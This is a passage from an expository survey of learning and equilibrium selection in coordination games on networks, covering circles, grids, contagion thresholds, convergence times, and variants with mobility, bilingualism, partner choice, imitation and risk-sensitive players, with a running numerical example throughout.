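If everyone plays 1, a single person playing 2 can convert the whole circle, because anyone with one neighbour playing 1 and the other playing 2 prefers 2. Likewise, a single person playing 3 can convert a circle where everyone plays 2. A circle where everyone plays 3 is much harder to upset. If someone plays 2 by mistake, each neighbour sees one person playing 2 and one playing 3, and so keeps playing 3.

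Under uniform matching, 38 people switching from 3 to 1 by mistake were enough to make strategy 2 the best response for everybody else. On the circle, a person who plays 1 by mistake makes her two neighbours switch to 2, but the people beyond them have one neighbour playing 2 and one playing 3, so they stay with 3. Once the person who played 1 revises her choice, strategy 3 spreads back from both sides. For 101 people, the numbers of mistakes needed to leave each convention are as follows.

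| Convention | Uniform matching | Circle with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| all-1 | 13 | 1 |
| all-2 | 40 | 1 |
| all-3 | 38 | at least 26 |

The same kind of counting as before gives the lower bound of 26. Two adjacent 3-players keep their strategy unless one of them or a neighbour makes a mistake, and each mistake can disrupt only four such pairs. Mistakes therefore select all-3 on the circle, where everyone earns 8, and all-2 under uniform matching, where everyone earns 7.

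A person with two neighbours is in the same position as someone who chooses based on a random sample of two people, and such samples also led to strategy 3. Strategy 3 is vulnerable when about 38 percent of people play 1 and the rest play 3, but someone who observes only two people never sees that mixture. The only mixture of 1 and 3 she can see is one player of each, and strategy 2 is then attractive only until the 1-player disappears.

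Strategy 3 benefits on the circle from doing better than either alternative in a direct comparison. Against an even mixture of 2 and 3, it earns 6.5 and strategy 2 earns 6. Against an even mixture of 1 and 3, it earns 4 and strategy 1 earns 3. Kandori and Rob call this property global pairwise risk dominance. It is weaker than ½-dominance, which strategy 3 lacks because strategy 2 earns 5 against the second mixture, more than either 1 or 3. The property does not determine the outcome under uniform matching. Pairwise comparisons matter more on the circle because two conventions meet along a narrow boundary, where people mostly see just those two strategies.

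Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer proved that when k is 1 and the game has three strategies, mistakes always select a strategy with this property. This can fail in games with more strategies. They also found a game in which mistakes select states where different parts of the circle keep different conventions.

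## How fast learning converges on other networks

On the circle, a single mistake can be enough to spread A to everyone. Most real networks are not circles, and although A also spreads quickly on some of them, on others the population can stay at all-B for longer than anyone could wait.

### Four neighbours on a grid

Weidenholzer explains a model from Ellison's 2000 paper in which people live on a grid and each meets their four nearest neighbours, to the north, south, east and west. Opposite edges of the grid join, so nobody lives at a border. In the running game, a person's payoffs depend on how many of their neighbours play A.

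| A-neighbours out of four | A earns | B earns | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | B |
| 1 | 2.25 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | A |

Suppose everyone to the left of a straight line plays A and everyone to the right plays B. A B-player next to the line stays with B because only 25 percent of her neighbours, one in four, play A, and the critical mass is 40 percent. The A-player across the line has three A-neighbours and stays with A. If nobody makes mistakes, even a square of four A-players can last forever, because each of them has two A-neighbours while the people around the square have at most one. The grid therefore has very many resting states where the two conventions coexist.

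Mistakes can still spread A across the grid. If one person in an all-B population switches to A by mistake, no neighbour follows and that person soon returns to B. But if two diagonal neighbours both switch to A by mistake, the other two people in their two-by-two square each have two A-neighbours. If those two revise before the first two switch back, all four play A and the square is stable.

From then on, single mistakes are enough for A to spread. If someone next to the square plays A by mistake, the person beside her who also borders the square now has two A-neighbours and switches to A. On a larger block, the next person along that side then switches too, and so on until the whole side plays A. Eventually A-players fill a complete row and a complete column of the grid. The B-player in each corner where the row and column cross then has two A-neighbours, so A spreads from there without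 further mistakes.

Since each of these steps can end in a steady state, the modified coradius of all-A is at most 2, however many mistakes the whole path requires. The population returns to all-A as long as one row and one column remain free of mistakes, so leaving it requires a mistake in every row or every column, which means at least ten mistakes on a ten-by-ten grid. All-A is therefore the only stochastically stable state on any grid with more than two rows and more than two columns, and the waiting time is of order ε^(−2) whatever the population size. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 periods, up to a constant factor.

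Mistakes can also shrink a block. A square of four people may vanish after one mistake, but if every side of a block has at least four people, a single mistake can add a side but cannot remove one. Montanari and Saberi (2008) note in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* that physicists call this process nucleation. Once a block exceeds some fixed size, it tends to grow, and its edge advances at a steady speed.

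### Networks on which best responses are enough

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asks when a strategy can spread with no mistakes after the start. His population is infinite, each person has a limited number of neighbours, and a chain of neighbours links any two people. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest critical mass at which a strategy can spread by best responses alone from some finite group to everyone. In the running game, A can spread if the threshold is at least 0.4.

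| Network | Contagion threshold | Can A spread? |
|---|---|---|
| line, one neighbour on each side | 1/2 | yes |
| grid, four nearest neighbours | 1/4 | no |
| grid, eight neighbours including diagonals | 3/8 | no |
| grid, all 24 people within two steps in each direction | 5/12 | yes |
| hierarchy, one superior and two subordinates each | 1/3 | no |

For the grids, the threshold is the share of A-neighbours that a B-player has at a straight edge. With 24 neighbours, ten are across the edge, and this 42 percent is just enough for the B-player to switch to A.

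No network has a threshold above one half. If people adopt a strategy only when more than half their neighbours already use it, each adoption reduces the number of links between adopters and non-adopters. The new adopter's links to earlier adopters no longer count, while her links to non-adopters now do. More than half her links are of the first kind, so the number falls by at least one. A finite group of initial adopters has finitely many links, and the number cannot fall below zero, so the strategy must stop spreading after finitely many adoptions.

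In the running game, B is a best response only if at least 60 percent of a person's neighbours play it, so a finite group of B-players cannot convert an infinite population of A-players by best responses alone, on any network. Contagion can move a population away from the efficient equilibrium, where everyone plays B, but not to it.

A strategy stops spreading when it reaches a group whose members interact mostly with one another. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are also in the group. If more than 60 percent of each member's neighbours belong to the group, and all members play B, then no member ever switches to A. On the four-neighbour grid, the players on one side of a straight line form a 75-percent-cohesive group. Morris proves that contagion fails exactly when, whatever finite group starts it, the remaining players include an infinite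 group that is cohesive enough.

The threshold is close to one half when a network has both low neighbour growth and uniformity. Low neighbour growth means that the number of people within n steps of a person grows more slowly than exponentially in n. Uniformity means that people far from the starting group all have roughly the same share of their neighbours on the side nearer to it. The hierarchy is perfectly uniform, but the number of people within reach multiplies at each level. A strategy that spreads quickly there reaches people who hardly deal with one another, so each of them has too few neighbours who have adopted it to follow. The four-neighbour grid has low neighbour growth but is not uniform enough, and larger neighbourhoods make it more uniform.

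Acquaintance networks are not much like a grid. Morris cites Stanley Milgram's finding from the 1960s that the median distance between two Americans was about five acquaintances. If the 200 million Americans of the time had stood in a circle, each knowing 250 people on either side, the median distance would have been 200,000. But fast growth does not always prevent contagion. If people on a line have ten neighbours on each side and also belong to a hierarchy with two subordinates each, most of their neighbours are still local. The threshold is therefore at least 10/23, or 43 percent, and A can still spread.

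The threshold also depends on starting from a finite group. If each person on the four-neighbour grid instead starts with A with some small probability, a result of Lee and Valentinyi suggests that the relevant threshold is one half rather than one quarter. On a very large grid, chance produces a big enough block of A-players somewhere. As the block grows, it reaches other A-players scattered along its edges, who help it spread as later mistakes otherwise would.

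Morris shows that the timing of revisions doesn't affect his threshold, except in borderline cases, as long as people switch only to best responses and get to revise from time to time. In Lawrence Blume's work on grids, which Weidenholzer summarises, people revise at random times. In one version they always choose a best response, and Blume found that the population reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium from most starting points. In the other they follow the logit rule, under which a mistake is less likely the more it reduces the person's payoff, and the population reaches the same equilibrium in the long run as the noise becomes small.

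### What sets the time scale

Under the logit rule, the time it takes to leave all-B depends on how much people lose by switching along the way. Suppose people switch from B to A one at a time, and we keep a running total of their net losses, given who has already switched. This total first rises and later falls. Let D be its peak under the order of switching that makes the peak as low as possible. If people care about their average payoff and all have the same number of neighbours, then when the noise level η is low, the average time to move from all-B to all-A is roughly of order e^(D/η).

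On the circle with one neighbour on each side, the first person to switch loses 2 and everyone after her gains 0.5, so D is 2. On the four-neighbour grid, the first person also loses 2. Someone who joins with one A-neighbour loses 0.75, and someone who joins with two gains 0.5. If the A-players keep to a compact block, their combined net loss peaks at 4 when the seventh person joins. After that, the first person on each new side loses 0.75 and each later person on that side gains 0.5, so a new side reduces the combined loss once it has three people.

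| Who meets whom | D with about 100 people | D with about 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| circle, one neighbour on each side | 2 | 2 |
| grid, four neighbours | 4 | 4 |
| everyone meets everyone | 41 | 401 |

Montanari and Saberi developed this idea for arbitrary networks. They put the people in some order and let them switch to A one by one. At each stage they count the links between A-players and B-players and subtract a bonus for A's payoff advantage. In the running game, this bonus is one fifth of the A-players' total number of neighbours. The network's "tilted cutwidth" is the highest value reached when the order is chosen to keep that highest value as low as possible. It is D in different units. They prove that the waiting time grows exponentially in the tilted cutwidth divided by the noise level, using the tilted cutwidth of the part of the network that is slowest to convert.

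The tilted cutwidth stays bounded as the population grows if the network fits into a space of fixed dimension with a limited number of people in any area of a given size and no link longer than some fixed distance. Grids of every dimension meet this condition. On random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the tilted cutwidth grows in proportion to the population, so the waiting time grows exponentially. In the running game, this holds with as few as three neighbours each.

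The grid and the random network differ because of how often neighbours share neighbours. In a random network where everyone has three neighbours, two people who know the same person hardly ever know each other. A group of A-players therefore forms a branching tree, and whoever joins it usually has only one A-neighbour out of three. She earns 2.33 from A but could earn 2.67 from B, so each such member adds about a third to the total loss. The losses turn into gains only after the group is a sizeable part of the population. On the grid, most people who join a block already have two A-neighbours.

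Adding long-range links to a grid can have the same effect. Montanari and Saberi give each person some extra links, and the probability of a link to another person falls as distance^(−r). On a flat grid, if r is below 2, many of these links are long, and the tilted cutwidth again grows in proportion to the population, provided A's advantage is small enough. If r is 2 or more, most of the extra links are fairly short. A then spreads much as it does on the grid, but small, tightly connected clusters are slow to switch at the end. Because of these clusters, the tilted cutwidth still grows at least as fast as log N / log log N.

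These results show that small neighbourhoods speed up convergence only if they overlap, which qualifies Ellison's earlier conclusion that small sets of neighbours make convergence fast. A population on a grid can converge quickly even when each person has 24 neighbours, while a population in a random network may never converge even though each person has only three.

### Waiting times that stay bounded

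A strategy that can start everywhere doesn't have to travel through the network. Morris describes a result of Peyton Young's that requires every person to belong to some small "close-knit" group, but doesn't require links between the groups. Suppose a country consists of separate groups of six people who all meet each other, and ε is 0.01. Each group moves from all-B to all-A after about 700 periods on average, and enough mistakes to move it back occur only about once in 50,000 periods. Almost all groups therefore play A within a few thousand periods, regardless of the number of groups.

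Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, give a general test for fast convergence. They hold the noise fixed, let the population size N grow, and measure time so that each person revises about once per unit. A population reaches a set of states quickly if the expected time to get there from every starting point stays bounded as N grows. It leaves the set slowly if the chance of moving any given distance away from it within any fixed time goes to zero as N grows. Convergence is fast if both conditions hold, so a population that reaches all-A quickly but leaves it at once does not qualify.

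A population reaches a set quickly if some non-negative measure of its distance from the set falls, on average, by at least a fixed amount c per unit of time whenever the population is outside the set. The expected wait is then at most the initial distance divided by c. A similar condition, together with a limit on how fast the state can move, ensures that the population leaves slowly.

In the running game with uniform matching, where everyone meets everyone, a large population whose mistakes are equally likely in every state stays near all-B unless the error rate exceeds 40 percent. Ellison and colleagues describe a 2013 result by Gabriel Kreindler and Young that under logit choice, by contrast, enough noise moves such a population quickly to near the risk-dominant equilibrium.

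In the running game, the noise is high enough when η is above about 0.73. At that level, when everyone plays B, only 6 percent of those who revise choose A by mistake. But as A becomes more common, people lose less payoff by choosing it, so more of them do, and the population no longer settles near all-B. With η = 0.8, a large population that starts at all-B reaches 50 percent A-players after about 12 units of time and settles at 97 percent. If people revise once a month, reaching 50 percent takes about a year, whether there are ten thousand people or ten million.

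The smaller A's advantage, the more noise the switch needs. If B earned 4.5 instead of 4 against B, the critical mass would rise from 40 to 45 percent and the required η from 0.73 to 1.02. The population would then settle at about 93 percent A-players. With too much noise, people choose almost at random and do not coordinate.

With somewhat more noise, the shape of the network stops mattering. Suppose η is 1 and everyone has the same number of neighbours. A person with a share s of neighbours playing A then chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(2 − 5s)), which is 12 percent if none of them play A and 95 percent if they all do. Each A-player appears in the same number of neighbourhoods, so the average of s over the population is x, the overall share of A-players. At x = 0.5, the arrangement least favourable to A is one in which about 41 percent of people have only A-players as neighbours and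 everyone else has about 15 percent. Even then, the average probability of choosing A is 52.3 percent, which is above the current share of 50 percent.

As long as at most half the population plays A, the average chance of choosing A exceeds the current share of A-players by at least 0.023, however those players are arranged. The expected share of A-players therefore rises by at least 0.023 per unit of time. If everyone starts with B, half the population plays A after at most about 22 units of time on average, whether on a circle, a grid or a random network.

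Kreindler and Young published a bound for such regular networks in 2014. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) removed the requirement that everyone have the same number of neighbours. It bounds the expected time until a given share of the population has adopted an innovation, and the bound does not depend on the network. The published version (2020) covers networks of any size, one-way links, and several competing innovations. Such a result is useful partly because in practice nobody knows the network precisely, and it keeps changing as people form and drop links.

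Ellison and colleagues also treat a mixture of local and global interaction. People live on a circle, and each person who revises responds to her two immediate neighbours and two people drawn at random from the whole population. In the running game she chooses A if at least two of these four play it. Without noise, A doesn't spread from a few clusters, because the person at the end of a row of A-players usually sees just one other A-player among the four, so the row shrinks. But if the error rate ε is above 6.5 percent, convergence is fast, and the share of A-players ends above 1 − 1.5ε, or about 90 percent when ε is 7 percent. The proof shows that this much noise is sufficient, but less might also be enough.

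### Where the results seem to conflict

Montanari and Saberi find that waiting times grow exponentially with the population on random regular networks, while Kreindler and Young find that they stay bounded on all regular networks as the population grows. Both results are correct because they take limits in a different order. Montanari and Saberi fix a network and let the noise go to zero, which gives the exponent D, and then compare larger and larger networks. Kreindler and Young's bound holds for a fixed amount of noise as the population grows.

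The noise needed for fast learning on every network depends on the size of A's payoff advantage. In the running game with uniform matching and η = 0.5, the population has a stable state near all-B, and the time to leave it grows exponentially with N. Fast learning therefore cannot be guaranteed on every network at that noise level. It can be guaranteed at η = 1, or at η = 0.5 if A's advantage is large enough, because each person who revises near all-B then has a high enough chance of choosing A, whatever her neighbours do.

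The two kinds of result also differ in what counts as arrival. Montanari and Saberi measure the time until everyone first plays A, whereas the bounds are on the time until a given share of the population does. When the noise is fixed, moments when no one in a large population is making a mistake are exponentially rare.

If people seldom err, the network largely determines whether the population leaves all-B within a reasonable time. The network matters much less if people rarely make mistakes that greatly reduce their payoff but fairly often make mistakes that reduce it only slightly. Which case fits better is an empirical question about how often people depart from best responses and how strongly that depends on what they stand to lose.

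### Random networks without mistakes

The results so far concern populations that start at or near all-B. *Best Response Dynamics on Random Graphs* (Chellig, Durbac and Fountoulakis, 2020) studies populations in which each person starts with A or B by coin toss. Any two people are neighbours with the same probability, independently of all other pairs, and everyone chooses a best response in every round. If the average number of neighbours is well above √N, then with high probability everyone plays the same strategy after at most four rounds.

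Games in which one strategy needs fewer supporters than the other settle faster and on sparser networks. In the running game, someone with many neighbours sees about 50 percent A-players at the start, and she needs only 40 percent to choose A. If the average number of neighbours exceeds a certain multiple of log N, everyone has at least 40 percent A-players among their neighbours, and the whole population plays A after a single round. This outcome depends mostly on the coin-toss start, because a dense network that started with 30 percent A-players would reach all-B just as fast, as a population does under uniform matching.

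On sparser networks, a few people keep playing B. Suppose Dora has three neighbours, two of whom know only her, and she and those two start with B. At most one third of her neighbours can ever play A, so she never switches, and neither do the two who know only her. Chellig and colleagues show that such stars disappear from the main connected part of the network once the average number of neighbours passes a threshold. In the running game, this threshold is (log N)/3 + log log N, or roughly seven for a million people.

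A lone A-player is unlikely to spread A widely in a random network. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) restates Duncan Watts's condition that a single adopter can set off a large cascade only if each new adopter converts, on average, more than one other person. In the running example, one A-neighbour is enough to convert only people with at most two neighbours. They have at most one other neighbour to pass A on to, so the average can never exceed one. If the critical mass were below one third, one A-neighbour would also convert people with three neighbours, who could each pass A on to two others.

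Dall'Asta studies random networks in which people also differ in how many adopters they require before they adopt. Using simulations and approximations from statistical physics, he finds that universal adoption, the efficient outcome in his model, can be stochastically stable even where small disturbances no longer set off a cascade. Yet best-response play often fails to reach it, because the number of equilibria with low or medium adoption grows exponentially with the population and play with little noise gets stuck in one of them. People who learn by reinforcement and give much weight to past experience also get stuck.

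### More neighbours make a convention more reliable

Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, also keep noise at a fixed level, but they study how often a population is perfectly coordinated in the long run rather than how quickly it gets there. Players follow the logit rule in a game where joint effort is worthwhile only if enough neighbours contribute, and the population counts as coordinated when everyone contributes or no one does. When everyone has K neighbours, the long-run probability of coordination rises with K, and the degree of rationality that suffices for a given probability falls in proportion to 1/K. For large populations with a given number of links, distributing the links equally works best.

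This depends on the assumption that people add up their payoffs from all neighbours instead of averaging them, so a person with more neighbours loses more payoff by making a mistake. In the running game with η = 2, someone at all-A plays B by mistake 4.7 percent of the time if she has two neighbours and 0.25 percent of the time if she has four. With average payoffs, her error rate would be the same in both cases.

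Additional links protect whichever convention a population already follows. When everyone plays B, the same change from two neighbours to four cuts mistakes from 12 percent to 1.8 percent. Designers may want this reliability in a network of robots, one of the applications Wang and colleagues have in mind, but it also makes a population slower to leave a convention that no longer suits it.

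## Changes to the model that lead to the efficient equilibrium

In the models with mistakes so far, people choose only between A and B. They cannot move or pick their partners, they switch one at a time, and they usually judge a strategy by its average payoff. Under these assumptions, rare mistakes select all-A in the running game. In other models, people have more freedom or judge strategies differently, and mistakes can then select all-B.

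### Moving away instead of switching

On Ellison's circle, A spreads because a B-player with an A-neighbour does better by switching to A. If she could leave, she might keep playing B somewhere else. Ely's *Local Conventions* lets people choose their neighbourhood as well as their strategy. When they choose both at once, only efficient strategies survive in the long run.

Weidenholzer presents a version with two locations. Everyone is equally likely to meet anyone else in the same location. A person who revises picks the location and strategy that would have given her the highest average payoff in the previous period. A person alone in a location earns less than at either equilibrium, so nobody moves to an empty location on purpose.

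Suppose 101 people live in one location and all play A. One of them moves to the empty location by mistake and plays B there. Anyone who joins her and plays B earns 4 instead of 3, so the others follow as they get the chance to revise. The population therefore reaches the efficient equilibrium after one mistake, instead of the 60 that uniform matching requires.

Leaving all-B takes many more mistakes than leaving all-A. Weidenholzer says it takes 40 percent of the population, though about a quarter can be enough. If one person settles in the empty location and plays A, the rest will join her once B earns less than 3 in their current location, which happens when 25 of the remaining 100 play A by mistake. Counting hers, leaving all-B takes 26 mistakes, while leaving all-A takes one, so mistakes still select all-B.

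The single mistake can lead to the efficient equilibrium only if one location is empty. If people live in both locations and all play A, a lone B-player meets only A-players and earns 0. In Weidenholzer's version, one location eventually empties because people who are indifferent between the two choose at random. If 101 people each choose by tossing a coin, they all end up in the same location only about once in 10^30 tries. The wait can therefore be extremely long in a large population unless some locations are vacant from the start.

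People must also care about their average payoff, because someone who cared about her total would not give up 300 from a hundred A-players to earn 4 from a single B-player. Weidenholzer notes that when Ely used total payoffs, mistakes selected the risk-dominant equilibrium in some cases.

How often people can move matters less. Ely also considers people who get more chances to change strategy than to change location. The efficient strategy persists whenever they have a real choice of location, and the share of time it is used stays above some positive bound even as moves become extremely rare.

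Many small locations can help people reach the efficient equilibrium even if nobody makes mistakes. Weidenholzer describes a 1997 model by Oechssler in which people start with random strategies, and everyone ends up playing B if at least one location settles on B. Suppose 100 people choose A or B by coin toss. In a single location, they have a 2 or 3 percent chance of settling on B. If they live in ten locations of ten people each, the chance that at least one location settles on B is at least 85 percent, because small groups more often start with an unusual mix of strategies.

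### When the better location is full

In practice people cannot always move where they like. Anwar (2002), in *On the Co-existence of Conventions*, assumes that neither of two locations can hold more than d times the average population, where d is between 1 and 2. The limit may exist because there is too little room or because some residents, whom he calls patriots, never leave. If the patriots in each location equal 30 percent of the average population, at most 1.7 times the average can gather in either one.

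If there are 200 people and d = 1.5, each location holds between 50 and 150 of them. While everyone plays A, people are indifferent between the locations and drift back and forth. When one location is down to 50 residents, 30 mistakes are enough to switch it to B. People then move in until it holds 150, and switching it back to A takes 60 mistakes.

With d = 1.1 the comparison comes out the other way. The smaller location never has fewer than 90 residents, so turning it to B takes 54 mistakes, while turning a full location of 110 back to A takes only 44. In general, the two numbers are equal when

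0.6(2 − d) = 0.4d,

which gives d = 1.2. Below this value, mistakes select all-A in both locations. Above it, one location plays A and the other plays B.

Mistakes do not select all-B in both locations for any d below 2. With d = 1.5, converting the 50 people left in the A-location to B takes 30 mistakes, but if everyone plays B, 20 mistakes can return a location of 50 to A. The people in the A-location cannot move to the B-location because it is full, and none of them gains by playing B alone. Three quarters of the population earn 4 and the rest earn 3, for an average of 3.75.

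If the limits differ, the location with less room plays B. Anwar calls this his most interesting result. The larger location can absorb most of the smaller one's residents, and when the smaller one is nearly empty, a few mistakes are enough to switch it to B.

Anwar takes the limits as given, but governments often set them. In *Social Planners and Local Conventions* (Shi, 2011), each location has a planner who decides how many people may live there and how freely they may move. If the planners care about the size of their populations as well as about efficiency, they block movement completely, and both locations end up at all-A, the worse equilibrium.

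### Paying to use both conventions

A person at the border between two conventions may be able to learn both, as people do with languages or payment cards. Goyal and Janssen (1997), in *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination*, add this option at an extra cost c. Someone who learns both conventions, whom we can call bilingual, can match any partner, and two bilingual people coordinate on the better convention.

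Suppose people live on a circle with one neighbour on each side. A person with one A-playing neighbour and one B-playing neighbour earns 2.5 from A, 2 from B and 3.5 − c from being bilingual, so she becomes bilingual if c is below 1.

Her A-playing neighbour now has one A-neighbour and one bilingual neighbour. He earns 3 from A and would earn 3.5 − c if he became bilingual too, so he does so if c is below 0.5. The first bilingual can then use B with both of her neighbours, so she drops A. The border has moved one place, and B spreads around the circle in this way.

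If c is between 0.5 and 1, her A-neighbour does not follow and the two conventions coexist. If c is above 1, nobody becomes bilingual and A spreads as in Ellison's model. Goyal and Janssen prove a similar result for people who meet everyone within a certain distance on a continuous circle. In their model, both conventions survive only at a single cost, which is 0.75 in the running game. B takes over at any lower cost if both communities are large enough at the start.

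When c is below 0.5, letting people use both conventions reverses Ellison's count of mistakes. One person who plays B by mistake in an all-A population can start the spread of B, because her neighbours may become bilingual before she switches back. Two adjacent people who are bilingual or play B never return to A by best responses. To leave all-B, at least one person in every adjacent pair must therefore make a mistake, which takes at least 51 mistakes on a circle of 101.

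Under uniform matching, bilinguals make it easier to reach all-B, but the outcome still depends on how many players start with A. With c = 0.5, a population that begins with only A-players and B-players ends at all-A if more than 75 percent of them play A. When nobody can use both, the threshold is 40 percent. Goyal and Janssen conclude that the initial sizes of the two communities matter more under uniform matching than on the circle.

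### Choosing partners

Moving to a new location means giving up every old relationship, so it may be more realistic to let people choose their partners one by one, as in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's 2005 model. Each person pays a fixed cost for every link she forms, and chooses her strategy and links together to maximise her total payoff. In Weidenholzer's simplified version, she earns payoffs only from the links she pays for.

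If a link costs 1.5, an A-player links to everybody, because she earns 3 from another A-player and 2 from a B-player. A B-player links only to other B-players, because she earns 4 from each of them and nothing from an A-player. If a share x of the population plays A, the payoff per potential partner is 2 + x − 1.5 for an A-player and (1 − x)(4 − 1.5) for a B-player, so A is the better choice only if x is above 57 percent.

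For any link cost κ between 0 and 2, the critical mass is 2/(5 − κ). It rises above one half when κ exceeds 1, which is 3 + 2 − 4 in terms of the payoffs. The table gives the number of mistakes needed in a population of 101.

| Cost of a link | Critical mass of A | Mistakes needed to leave all-B | Mistakes needed to leave all-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 45 | 56 |
| 1.5 | 57% | 58 | 43 |
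| 2.5 | 75% | 75 | 25 |

Mistakes select all-A when links cost less than 1 and all-B when they cost more. Expensive links help B because B-players save the cost of linking to A-players. But the number of mistakes needed to switch in either direction still grows with the population, so the switch to all-B can take as long as any other switch under uniform matching.

The result also depends on people choosing links and strategies together. In a 2002 model by Jackson and Watts, people choose the two separately, and a link has a cost for both partners. If the cost is low, mistakes again select all-A. If it is high, mistakes select both equilibria, because a pair using either convention can form by mistake and others can then join it one at a time.

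Free movement leads to all-B in Ely's model, while low linking costs lead to all-A in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's. Weidenholzer attributes the difference to the payoffs. Players in Ely's model care about their average payoff, so they prefer a few good partners to many mediocre ones. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, players care about their total payoff, so they accept every partner who adds more than the link costs.

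A limit on the number of links forces people to be selective even when they maximize their total payoff. Staudigl and Weidenholzer find that the efficient equilibrium prevails if people can keep few links or if links are expensive. If everyone in the simplified model above can keep only one link, a single B-player is enough to draw everyone away from all-A, because they can all link to her and earn 4 before the link's cost. Leaving all-B requires 100 of the 101 people to make a mistake, because two remaining B-players can link to each other and have no reason to switch.

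### Copying whoever did best

People who do not know the payoffs may copy others, but this need not change the outcome. In the original model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, people imitate by adopting whichever strategy earned more on average after everybody has met everybody else, and mistakes still select all-A.

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) change the model so that each person meets only one randomly chosen partner in every round. Weidenholzer explains the model with a simple rule under which people who revise their strategy copy whoever earned most in the last round.

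Suppose 100 people play A and two of them switch to B by mistake. If these two meet, they earn 4 each while the A-players earn at most 3, so everyone who revises copies B. Two mistakes are therefore enough to leave all-A. Leaving all-B takes at least 50 mistakes, because it requires a round in which no two B-players meet.

The switch to all-B can also be quick. If everyone revises in every round and the error rate is 1 percent, two mistaken B-players meet about once in 200 rounds in a population of 100, and about once in 20 rounds in a population of 1,000, because the larger population contains more pairs.

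Robson and Vega-Redondo's own rule is to copy the strategy with the highest average payoff among those who used it in that round. Leaving all-A still takes two mistakes, and leaving all-B takes 34. The two rules select the same equilibrium but differ greatly in speed, although Weidenholzer says that they give very similar results. A population of 1,000 has about ten mistaken B-players in a typical round. If two of them meet and the other eight earn nothing, B's average is 0.8. People who compare averages will therefore leave all-A only after a round with very few mistakes, nearly all made by people who are matched with each other. Leaving all-A takes about 500 rounds on average with 100 people and several hundred thousand with 1,000.

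So B spreads quickly only if people notice the successful pair and ignore everyone who failed with B. People may behave this way. Weidenholzer cites decision experiments by Barron and Erev in which high recent payoffs attracted people even to options with a low expected return.

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer study people on a circle who copy the most successful person among themselves and their neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, all-A still wins in the running game, but narrowly. Two adjacent A-players can survive in an otherwise all-B population, and A can then spread one mistake at a time, while B needs three adjacent players to survive in an otherwise all-A population.

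In larger neighbourhoods, B-players inside a row have mostly B-neighbours and earn more than any A-player can. With three neighbours on each side, the two people in the middle of a row of six B-players each earn 20, while an A-player earns at most 18. The A-players next to the row see this and copy them, so B spreads. Six mistakes are enough to reach all-B, and on a circle of 101 people, leaving it takes at least 17.

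Information from slightly further away has the same effect. Suppose people play only with their immediate neighbours but can also see what those neighbours' other neighbours do and earn. In a row of three B-players, the middle one earns 8 in total, the highest possible payoff. The A-players next to the row can see her and copy B, so three mistakes are enough to reach all-B. Leaving it takes at least 34 mistakes. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer extend this result to arbitrary networks that contain enough separate neighbourhoods.

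### Moving as a group

When everyone plays A, nobody switches to B alone, but two people who play only with each other would both gain by switching together. Avrachenkov and Singh (2015) build a learning process on such joint moves in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*. In every period a random group forms, and its members change their actions together if this makes each of them strictly better off.

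The process can stop only at a strong Nash equilibrium, Robert Aumann's term for one in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. In the two-player running example, the only such equilibrium is the one where both play B. If both play A, they leave that equilibrium without any mistake as soon as they form a group. They can leave the equilibrium where both play B through one mistake, because a group's joint error counts as a single mistake here, but they soon return.

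Counting errors this way makes the theory less selective in larger games. One group error can lead from any state to any other, so every strong equilibrium is equally easy to reach. Avrachenkov and Singh prove that all strong equilibria are stochastically stable, along with any cycles that groups cannot leave through improving moves.

Group size is a more serious obstacle in a large population. If 101 people meet uniformly and all play A, a group that switches to B gains only if each member meets other members more than 75 percent of the time. The group therefore needs at least 77 people, more than the 60 mistakes that would be enough to start the switch. On a circle, the whole population has to move together, because any smaller group has members at its edge who would earn less than 3. Joint moves therefore help most when small groups keep to themselves. In other cases, people need some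 way to organise, possibly through costless messages.

### Learning from disappointment

Some people judge a payoff against what they have come to expect. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, models this with players who observe only their own payoffs, which may include some random error. Each player chooses actions with certain probabilities and raises the probability of the action she has just used. The increase is proportional to a factor φ, which depends on her payoff u and her aspiration level ρ, a slowly changing average of her past payoffs:

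φ = u if u is at least ρ, and φ = max(h, u + ζ(u − ρ)) otherwise.

The constant ζ measures how much disappointment counts, and h is a small positive minimum. Suppose ζ is 1 and a player expects 3.5. If she plays B and earns 4, then φ is 4. If she plays A and earns 3, then φ is 2.5, although 3 would not have disappointed her if she had never earned more. Having earned 4 in the past makes A less attractive to her until her expectations fall again.

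As in the other models, players occasionally choose at random. Chasparis gives conditions under which play settles on pure Nash equilibria in games where, from every state, some sequence of individual improvements leads to such an equilibrium. The running game has this property, but the theorem also requires positive payoffs, so we would first have to add a constant, such as 1, to every payoff. Whether the players reach the efficient equilibrium depends on further conditions. These depend on how aspirations affect each step of the path between equilibria, so counting mistakes as before is not enough.

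### People who like risk

B is the gamble in the running game, since it earns either 4 or nothing, while A earns 3 or 2. So far people have cared only about the average. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let them care about the risk as well. A person values an uncertain payoff Z at

(1/β) log E[e^(βZ)],

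where E stands for the average over possible partners. This is the entropic risk measure. When β is positive, high payoffs count for more and the person likes risk. When it is negative, low payoffs count for more and she dislikes risk. When β is close to zero, the value is roughly the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance.

When the opponent is equally likely to play A or B, A has an average payoff of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25, while B has an average payoff of 2 and a variance of 4. A player with β = 0.5 values A at 2.56 and B at 2.87, so she chooses B. With β = −0.5, she values A at 2.44 and B at 1.13, so she chooses A.

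The critical mass of A-players becomes

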